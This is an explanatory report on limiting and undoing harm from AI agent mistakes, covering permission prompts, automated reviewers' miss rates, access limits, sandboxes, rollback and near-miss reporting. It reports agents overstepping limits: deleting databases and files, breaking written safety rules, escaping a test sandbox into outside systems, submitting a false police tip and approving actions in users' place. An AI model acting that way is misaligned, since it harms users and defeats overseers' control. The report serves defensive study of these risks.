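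Anthropic's earlier article fills part of that gap. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user.

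These 52 cases also suggest that the August study understates what a person can add. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so people caught some of them at the prompt, possibly including some that the reviewer missed. In the August study, the person added only 6 refusals in 1,053, but the commands in that study were dangerous whatever the user wanted. Real overreach often depends on what the user intended. An automated reviewer that saw Dana's request to "clean up old files" could not know that she meant "archive", but Dana could catch the mistake if she read the prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action.

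Data from ordinary use weakly favour the reviewer. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

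An agent that runs for longer also has more opportunities to do harm. In the August study, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the reviewer let through 11.0%, about an eighth as many. The reviewer would lose this advantage if auto mode led people to give agents so much more work that the agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. That seems unlikely for now, since Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

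Outside evidence is mixed. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their own monitoring program. When it could block actions directly, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

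### Which decisions should go to a person?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a hypothetical system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second has more oversight and a worse outcome. Hossain and colleagues measured a median decision time of 33 seconds with the prompt that worked best. At that pace, five decisions take less than three minutes, and five hundred take more than four and a half hours. An employer that wants people to think about five of those five hundred actions needs another way to handle the other 495, such as an automated reviewer or tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

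Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it found that people refuse only one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes more sense if these reviews are rare and the prompt explains what will change, since people did best in experiments that gave them few requests and clear information. However, none of these experiments tested how people respond to a single important prompt after days without one. Bainbridge would have expected them to respond poorly, because she thought operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

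Auto mode could have the same problem. When the reviewer keeps blocking an agent and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user may not have been following the session, but has to judge an agent that has already attempted several risky actions. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who took over in an emergency also had to act on minimal information until they had time to check and think.

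Research on habituation suggests making these rare prompts look different from routine ones or require a different kind of response. A prompt that made Dana type "delete 3,412 files" would have been harder to answer out of habit than an "Allow" button, at least the first few times.

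## Which limits on access contain a mistake?

The best way to contain a mistake is to keep live data, and the passwords to it, away from the agent altogether. Giving the agent its own account, making its credentials expire and requiring a second person's approval also help, but each has gaps. No limit on access can stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. The principles behind these limits are about half a century old, but researchers have barely begun to measure how well they work for agents.

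### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure systems. Levchenko was still showing the original page to students at UC San Diego in *Principles* (2017). Four of the eight principles apply directly to mistakes with agents.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Dana's agent needed to move files out of finished projects. If her firm had let it move files but not delete them, the agent would have archived the hospital drawings when it misread "clean up".

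Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. The argument for this is that people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly refused than when it is wrongly granted. Suppose Dana lists the folders that her agent may open and forgets one. The agent cannot do part of its work, so she soon notices and spends a few minutes adding the folder. If she instead gives the agent access to the whole drive except for the folders she lists, and forgets to list the hospital project, she gets no error message and the mistake becomes a latent error.

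Separation of privilege means that an important action needs two keys, held by different people, programs or organisations. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. With two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to cause harm. For an agent, the second key might be approval from someone who did not request the work.

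Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for people to routinely use it correctly, and that it should match how they think about what they are protecting. Dana was thinking of finished projects, but the option on her set-up screen was a drive, so she had to translate one into the other while in a hurry.

Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) reports that least privilege and separation of privilege became standard security practice. Complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access every time, did not catch on. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five other national agencies, warns of systems that check permissions only at start-up. In such a system, an agent that runs for weeks may keep using an "allow" decision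 after the reason for it has gone.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with authority that its user does not have. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about 11 years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" because he had changed minor details.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in its own folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

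Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two masters and could not identify whose authority it was using. He pointed out that its code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when somebody else added the permission to write in the folder, which makes this a latent error in Reason's sense. Extra rules were a poor remedy, because banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole folder would have blocked legitimate requests. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

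His preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could only give tokens they already had. Attaching a single document to a request, instead of connecting a whole drive, limits an agent in much the same way.

The agencies give a modern version of Hardy's story. A company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad permission to write to the company's computers. Somebody outside the IT department asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the person asking does not. The person in the agencies' example is a malicious insider, but a new employee who made the same request in good faith would cause the same damage.

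One remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which lets an agent do only what the person asking could do directly. Goel recommends these tokens for agents that run on company-wide credentials. They would not have helped Dana, whose agent never exceeded her own permissions. To cover both problems, an agent's access has to satisfy three conditions at once:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the employer lets the agent do ∩ what the task needs

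The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The last set is the hardest to define, because somebody has to know what a task needs before the agent starts, and the request may be vague.

### "Fix the billing bug"

Marcus, a fictional programmer at a subscription company, hears that some customers have been paying twice. He tells an agent to "fix the billing bug". The cause is code that resends a charge whenever the payment company is slow to reply. The agent instead notices pairs of identical rows in the invoice table, guesses that they are the bug, and sets out to delete one row from each pair. Some pairs are genuine, because a few customers bought two subscriptions on the same day.

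The task needs only the billing code and some test data, but Marcus's work session also gives access to the production database, the payment company's service and his email, and lets him release new code. An agent that inherits all this could delete the live invoices, refund payments it mistook for duplicates, email the customers to apologise and publish its changes.

| Limit, applied alone | What the wrong guess could reach | What the limit leaves open |
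|---|---|---|
| None (inherited access) | Live invoices, refunds, email, released code | Everything Marcus can do |
| Separate identity | Whatever the company grants the agent | Everything, if Marcus copies his own permissions |
| Two-hour credentials for billing work | Billing code and invoices | Deletion of live invoices within the two hours |
| Sandbox | A copy of the code | Outside systems, if the sandbox contains their passwords |
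| Test database only | Test invoices | A bad fix that Marcus later releases |
| Second approval for production changes | Only production changes that a colleague also accepts | Marcus's email and files, which need no approval |

An agent with a separate identity has its own account and keys. Saltzer and Schroeder called any entity to which a system grants permissions a "principal", and treated it as the unit of accountability. If the agent uses Marcus's account, the logs record its actions as his. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A separate account lets the company give the agent less access than Marcus has and cut the agent off without locking him out, though it does not limit the agent's access by itself. The agencies also advise keeping a register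 of agents and refusing access to any that are not on it.

Short-lived credentials stop working when the job ends, which protects against the mistake of leaving a key where an agent can later find it, as happened at PocketOS. They do little to limit the damage from a wrong guess during the job, since PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds to delete a database. Limiting that damage requires restricting each credential to one task, so a credential that expires quickly but gives access to everything is a weak safeguard.

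A sandbox suits Marcus's task well because the agent can experiment on an isolated copy of the code, which he can then throw away. But a sandbox can fail. In one OpenAI test, models including GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and then entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the test was meant to measure the models' maximum hacking ability and that OpenAI had deliberately left off the usual safeguards. An agent fixing a billing bug is much less likely to look for such a flaw. When the problem is an ordinary mistake, the sandbox is more likely to fail because somebody left a password or an open connection inside it.

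Separating test from production systems fails in a similar way. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but the key it found also worked in production. The two environments therefore need different credentials as well as different databases. A test database that contains real customer records is also a second place they can leak from.

Two-person approval requires a colleague to accept a change before it reaches customers. AWS normally had such a rule, but it did not apply to the engineers whose agent took down Cost Explorer. The colleague also has to check the change carefully, and people do this badly when requests are frequent, so the measure works best for the few actions that reach production.

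Marcus could apply all these limits and still release a bad fix. Suppose the agent writes code that merges identical charges. The tests pass because no test customer has two subscriptions, and both programmers approve the change. The company then undercharges some customers. Access controls cannot prevent this because Marcus asked the agent to change the billing code.

### What 21 permission systems leave out

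Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that researchers proposed from 2024 to 2026 to let users set limits on their agents, and found three common aims. Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules in plain English or predicting them from the request. Eleven write the rules in a formal language with an exact meaning. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, which means ordinary software or the user decides whether an action breaks a rule, instead of a language model that might answer differently next time.

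No system fully achieves all three aims. Of the 12 that keep effort low, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has both. This is probably because people find it easiest to state limits loosely, while software can only enforce exact ones. Somebody has to translate "don't touch anything important" into a list of databases, and a language model may get the translation wrong. Michael and Roesner still think a system that achieves all three aims is technically feasible.

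Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this, except that Claude Cowork offered no way to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it. If Dana's office used such an agent, an old session could be a latent error.

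Other settings were misleading. The Claude chatbot had an option called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft under that setting without asking. Michael and Roesner concluded that a language model was sometimes approving actions in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before it used Gmail. In agent mode, where it controlled a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking and offered no permission settings for the browser. A user who had learned the rules in one mode would have misunderstood the other. All five products are closed and change often, so some of these faults may already be gone.

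### Does removing access work in practice?

Michael and Roesner compared designs without testing how much harm each one prevents. Goel tested some simple limits in a small experiment, but it included none of the 21 systems. He ran four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one.

| Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Successful tasks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
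| Approved list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 → 6 |
| Passwords removed from the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Policy check on release scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Filter for malicious instructions in files | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 → 10 |

The first two zeros are nearly inevitable, because an agent cannot misuse a command line it does not have or read a password that is not there. The more useful result is that the agent could still do its work. It completed every task without the passwords and one fewer with the shorter list of tools, a difference that could easily be chance.

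Ten runs are too few to rule out that removing the passwords makes some tasks fail. If it made one in ten fail, ten successes in a row would still happen about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Goel also chose tasks that did not need the access he removed, and he accepts that legitimate work in large companies may need broader authority.

The filter did worst because it had to recognise harmful text among legitimate instructions. Removing a password doesn't require that judgement, and it protects against both confused and deceived agents. This suggests that Marcus should take the production password out of the agent's environment before working on rules about how the agent may use it.

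### What developers restrict

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Each described the controls their team had used against one risk. Fifteen had fixed some of the agent's steps or answers in advance, nine had limited access to data and tools by permission, eight had restricted which tools the agent could use or how, and seven had required a person to confirm or revise its actions. These figures probably understate how many of the products use each control, because a team might have used more controls against risks the interview did not cover. However, Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had worked on such risks.

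Some restrictions applied to combinations of tools. One developer's agent could use a confidential sales database or Google Search, but never both together, because a search might send confidential data outside the company. Separate permissions for the two tools would not have prevented such a leak. Priya's agent needed a similar rule for internal plans and outgoing email.

Only a limit outside the model can make a bad action impossible. Many teams instead wrote their limits into the agent's instructions, and eight developers worried that the agent would break them. "So the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints," one said. Another team's cybersecurity staff had caught its agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a machine. PocketOS's agent had also broken written safety rules.

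### What national agencies advise

The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start small, and widen an agent's access as they gain confidence. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, put privileges first in its list of risks, because a single compromise does more damage when an agent has too many privileges.

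Several recommendations would have applied to Marcus. The agencies want credentials that expire when a job is done, agents that cannot change their own privileges, and a person's approval before any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Claude's hidden approval of an email draft seems to go against that advice, although the stakes of a draft are low.

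The guidance is expert advice, and the agencies report no tests of how much each measure helps. They say that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature. Most of their scenarios also involve an attacker. This focus on attackers matters less for limits on access than for other measures, because an agent without permission to delete invoices cannot delete them, whether the instruction comes from an attacker or from Marcus.

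In July, after the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the core of this advice. It encouraged organisations to keep exploring AI for cyber defence and did not tell them to stop using agents. But a company that followed the May guidance literally would not give an agent any access to its billing system, and many companies already let agents do more than the guidance allows.

### Why two agents are a weaker check than two people

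The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Fourteen of the IBM developers had used some kind of automatic validation, often a second model that checked the first one's output. This is easier than asking a colleague, but it is a poor substitute for separation of privilege.

A second check is valuable to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss a dangerous action with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is m² + ρm(1 − m). Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If the reviewers always miss the same actions, 10% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

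Two agents are likely to make the same mistakes, because they may run on the same model and usually read the same files. If Marcus's first agent takes identical invoices for duplicates, a second agent that sees only the same table may well agree. It may also accept the first agent's summary as fact. A colleague in sales might remember the customer who wanted two subscriptions. People share habits and blind spots too, but they usually know different things about the business.

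Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold the two keys, provided that the programs were distinct. But two agents often depend on one administrator, who chose their model, wrote their instructions and issued their credentials. A single mistake by that administrator can disable both checks, whereas the two people who turn the keys of a safe-deposit box don't depend on shared settings. A colleague who approves a release also has a reason to check it, because they can expect questions if it goes wrong.

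Seventeen of the 35 IBM developers worried that their automatic controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves ran on language models. One described a checking agent as "another point of failure". In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review each other's work did not reliably make a team more careful.

Two inattentive people are still a poor safeguard. If each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and they decided independently, they would let through about 75% (0.864² ≈ 0.75), far more than the single automated reviewer did. An agent is the better first check on a long stream of routine commands, while two people are better at checking a rare decision that depends on knowledge outside the files, as long as both read what they are approving.

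### What the limits cost

Someone has to set up and maintain the limits. Twenty-two of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering work needed to reduce risks, and Lee and colleagues note that this work continues after release because the controls need updating. Nine said they had put such work off under time pressure. A small firm like Dana's may have nobody who could do it.

Detailed limits can also introduce errors. Goel warns that a mistake in a policy may open a gap or break something that worked. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to keep protection small and simple, a principle they called economy of mechanism. They reasoned that nobody notices an unwanted path into a system during normal use, since normal users do not try to take it. Hardy's 14 "ands" and "ors" were hard to check for the same reason. A simple rule, such as keeping all production passwords out of the agent's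 environment, is less flexible than a detailed policy but much easier to verify.

Limits can also block legitimate tasks. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said. In an invented example, Marcus's team gives its agents 200 tasks a week, the limits wrongly block 5% of them, and each blocked task takes 15 minutes to sort out. The team loses two and a half hours every week. The accident that the limits guard against may never happen, and if they do prevent one, probably nobody will know.

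People in that position tend to widen the access. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and never reviews the decision. A programmer may paste his own password into an agent's settings to meet a deadline, which is a well-meant violation in HSE's sense. A limit that people routinely bypass may be worse than a looser one they follow, because the company wrongly believes it is protected.

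The easiest way to get more access should therefore also be safe. If Marcus needs real invoices to reproduce the bug, his company could let him request read-only access for that task, have a colleague answer within minutes, and end the access that evening. He would then have little reason to lend the agent his own password.

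## How can mistakes be noticed and undone?

Limits on access do not catch every mistake, so people also need ways to notice and reverse the rest. They can usually restore files and databases if someone has saved an earlier copy where the agent cannot delete it, and if that copy has not expired. They cannot take back a message that an outsider has read. Noticing a mistake quickly therefore matters as much as having the tools to undo it. Agents that can rewind their own work do much better on test tasks, but they can only rewind changes to files they control.

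### Which actions can people reverse?

If Dana's agent renames a folder, she can rename it back. If it emails the hospital drawings to the wrong client, she can delete the message from her Sent folder, but the client still has the drawings. Many actions fall between these two. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

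| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time |
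| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without explicit permission |

An action counts as restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log that only lists the deleted files doesn't meet the first condition, because it doesn't preserve their contents.

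Leaking a secret is irreversible in this scheme, but the harm depends on the secret. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can make the published copy useless by changing the password, but there is no similar remedy for a patient's diagnosis.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They classed 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the draft label for only 75. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six.

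The same tool can also belong to different classes in different settings. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from an editor that supports formatting.

Letting an agent make restorable changes without asking does not necessarily reduce the number of permission prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to records of 1,209 harmless test runs, and it would have produced 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 under a simpler policy based on whether an action reads or writes data. Their policy also requires approval before an agent sends anything out after reading data, which adds prompts.

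### Previews and typed confirmations

A preview shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Before deleting files, for example, software can list every file that matches the request. Dana's permission prompt was a poor preview because it named only the first ten of 3,412 items. She would have learned more from a note that architects had opened 41 of the files that month than from a longer list of names.

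A preview can also go out of date. If the software repeats its search after Dana approves, it may delete a file that somebody added in the meantime, so the software should act only on the items she saw. A preview usually doesn't cover indirect effects either, such as a second program that repeats every deletion at the firm's other office.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show more clearly whether an action can be undone. Dana's prompt could have shown whether the files would stay in the recycle bin or be permanently deleted. The recommendation seems sensible, and it fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people stopped more unsafe requests when a prompt showed the consequences. But their experiment did not test information about reversibility.

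Some services make people type the name of what they are about to delete, as GitHub does for code repositories. This can catch slips, because a programmer who meant to delete "billing-test" but selected "billing-live" has a good chance of noticing while typing. It does not catch a mistake in Reason's narrower sense, because a programmer who wrongly believes that nobody uses "billing-live" will type the name anyway. The method also works better for a single item than for a list of thousands.

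An agent that operates a website through a browser can complete a typed confirmation itself, by reading the name on the screen and typing it into the box. The confirmation protects against the agent's mistakes only if it has to come through something the agent does not control, such as an app on the user's phone.

### Delays before an action becomes final

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can stop it, and a recycle bin keeps deleted files for longer so that the user can restore them.

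The right length for an undo period depends on how soon people notice the mistake. Someone who picks the wrong "Chris" often notices just after pressing "Send", so half a minute to undo it helps. An architect may not look for deleted hospital drawings for months, in which case keeping them in the bin for 30 days is not long enough.

Delays fail when there is a way around them. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the PocketOS agent used an interface that had no delay. Dana's agent emptied the recycle bin when she asked for more space. A delay is more dependable if the service applies it to every interface and the agent's account cannot shorten it. However, delays also hold up urgent messages and keep data for longer when somebody has good reason to erase it.

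### Rollback, and the work it can destroy

Databases have long had a form of undo called a transaction. A program makes a group of changes provisionally, then either commits them, making them permanent, or rolls them back, discarding them all. Marcus's agent could remove the supposed duplicate invoices inside a transaction and compare the new total with the payment company's records. If the totals disagreed, it could roll back before any customer noticed.

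An agent can't roll back a database update after it is committed, and it may not know when the commit happens. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before reporting back to the agent, so there was nothing left to roll back when they issued the rollback command. They could reverse the update only because they had saved the old values beforehand.

Undoing a mistake can also destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent edits a report on Monday, a colleague adds a paragraph on Tuesday, and somebody restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday to remove the agent's edit. The colleague's paragraph disappears too. In tests of this situation, restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. A program that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits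 had changed the same line, and the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

The same thing happened in a database when Waghmare and Sufi removed a table that the agent had created, which also erased a row added to it afterwards. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compares the restored state with the original would count this as a success.

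These were small tests with invented data, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they do not show how often undo fails in real workplaces. But they suggest that an agent should not undo its own changes without checking whether anyone's later work depends on them.

### Agents that rewind their own work

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the system, such as a payment.

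*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more thoroughly tested designs. Each time the model makes a decision, the software records the conversation so far and the state of the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point to return to. The software then restores both the conversation and the files, and adds the agent's summary of what went wrong.

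Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it could only carry on from its mistakes and 87.8% when it could rewind. The gain was smaller on an existing set of command-line tasks, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In another test, they took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and gave the agent another chance from the same point. It finished the task in 30% of the runs with rewinding and in 8% without.

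In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it had to preserve. Without rewinding, it later made damaged replacements whose contents did not match the originals. Rewinding restored the originals and kept the repairs the agent had already made elsewhere.

Every part of the design was necessary. When the software restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. The agent was probably working from a record that no longer matched its files. Without the note about what had gone wrong, the success rate was 51.2%.

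These figures measure completed tasks, not harm undone. The software cannot reverse anything outside the workspace, such as a sent email or a request to another company's service. Each time the agent submitted its work in the tests, it also received a message naming the first requirement it had failed. Dana's agent would get no such message after deleting the hospital drawings. Rahman and colleagues found that agents often fail to notice their own mistakes.

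*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar tool, which an agent calls with a stated reason. The tool's instructions tell the agent to go back when, for example, its actions "rest on an assumption you now believe is wrong". An agent that still believes Dana's list of finished projects has no reason to call the tool. Rewinding suits errors that cause visible trouble during the task, and someone other than the agent has to catch the rest.

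### Protected backups and automatic stops

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent cannot delete it. A firm can store the backup under a separate account whose password the agent never sees. Some storage services also let a customer lock a backup for a fixed period, during which not even the customer's administrators can delete it.

Even a protected backup may not restore everything. A firm that copies its data every night loses up to a day's work when it restores a copy, and half a day on average. If nobody has practised restoring a copy, the firm may find out during an emergency that the copy is incomplete. The backup may also contain the mistake. Suppose a firm keeps its last 30 nightly copies. If an agent enters wrong prices in the catalogue and nobody notices until a customer complains 40 days later, every copy will have the wrong prices.

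Automatic stops limit the damage while it is happening. If people at Dana's firm rarely delete more than 100 files in an hour, the file server can suspend any account that exceeds that number. At 300 files per minute, her agent would reach the limit after 20 seconds, leaving 3,312 of the 3,412 files untouched. The firm would have to lift the limit for large, intended clean-ups, and staff who lift it often may leave it off.

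Whether the limit works depends on what it counts. PocketOS's agent deleted a whole database with one command, so a limit on the number of records affected might have stopped it, but a limit on the number of commands would not have. No limit on volume helps when the agent sends a single confidential file to a stranger. Stopping the agent halfway can also cause problems, such as refunds going to only half of the customers, so the software needs to record which steps it completed.

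After an agent is stopped, a person should usually decide what happens next. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can "make the situation worse by taking additional actions based on that first mistake". An agent that tries to repair the damage may also overwrite files that a person would need for recovery.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

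On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip form about a real murder. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

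The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). That was 81 days after the model sent it, which includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then report it.

The tip did little harm because the website's system had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. If a detective had read it in July, officers might have spent weeks looking for a person who did not exist. A correction on 19 July would have prevented nearly all of that work, while one in October would have come too late. So even when nobody can retract a message, early detection can limit what people do because of it.

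For any mistake, recovery is possible only if

time to notice + time to respond < time for which recovery remains possible

An email delay of 30 seconds, Railway's 48 hours and a 30-day recycle bin would all have run out long before day 81.

The evidence of the tip existed all along. The police found it in the website's records as soon as they knew to look, and Anthropic could examine what its own model had done. Anthropic was also slow to find the break-ins during its security tests. A review that began on 23 July uncovered three incidents, the earliest from April, which Anthropic disclosed that month. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At PocketOS, by contrast, the loss of the database was obvious within a day because customers could not work without it.

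People tend to notice mistakes that break something, but a false tip looks like any other tip. To catch mistakes like that, someone has to check what the agent did even when nothing seems wrong. A daily list of the forms Claude had submitted might have exposed the murder tip the next morning, if the list was short enough for a person to read.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that this case and the others it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", though that judgement cannot cover cases the company has not found.

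### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

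The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. In 1976 NASA took over handling the reports so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so the programme is not entirely blame-free.

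James Reason argued for the same approach in his 2000 article. He wrote that an organisation cannot find the situations that repeatedly lead people into error without reports of near misses, and that people will report only if they trust that they won't be punished for honest errors.

It is hard to measure how much reporting has contributed to aviation's safety record. The FAA also required large airliners to carry ground-proximity alarms after the TWA crash, and aircraft, radar and training all improved in the following decades. The number of reports does not show how often errors happen, because reporting is voluntary.

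Evidence from other fields on how reliably people report problems is mixed. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not recognise that an event should be reported. Office workers did better in the phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, where they kept reporting throughout. But they were reporting somebody else's attack, which is easier than telling a manager that they approved a deletion without reading it.

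Near misses are easier to record with agents than with pilots, because the software can log them without anyone having to confess. It could log every command that a reviewer blocks or a user refuses. Anthropic did something similar when it collected real cases of overreach to test its automated reviewer. The logs would not include Dana's reason for giving her agent access to the whole drive, and she is more likely to explain it if she does not expect a reprimand.

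Sharing information about mistakes between companies is harder. TWA's pilots needed to know about United's near miss, and Railway's other customers would have benefited from an early warning about its tokens. Anthropic's October report describes several kinds of unintended actions but omits some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. NASA can publish more about a confusing approach chart because the details do not help an attacker.

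### Does easy undo make people careless?

If Dana knows that she can restore any file, she may stop reading the prompts. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Later work has mostly found a smaller effect or none. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, for example, found that belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

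The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they checked an agent, partly according to the consequences of its actions. This is indirect evidence, but they would probably check less if they could easily reverse the result. Checking less can be a sensible use of limited attention. If undo recovers nine mistakes in ten, people would have to make ten times as many mistakes before they lost as much as they did without it.

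The outcome is worse if the carelessness spreads to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose Dana gets used to approving file changes carelessly because she can reverse them, and then approves emails the same way. If she lets through 20% more misdirected emails, the firm suffers about 20% more harm from them, however good its backups are. The research on how habituation spreads between kinds of message gives some reason to expect carelessness to spread in this way.

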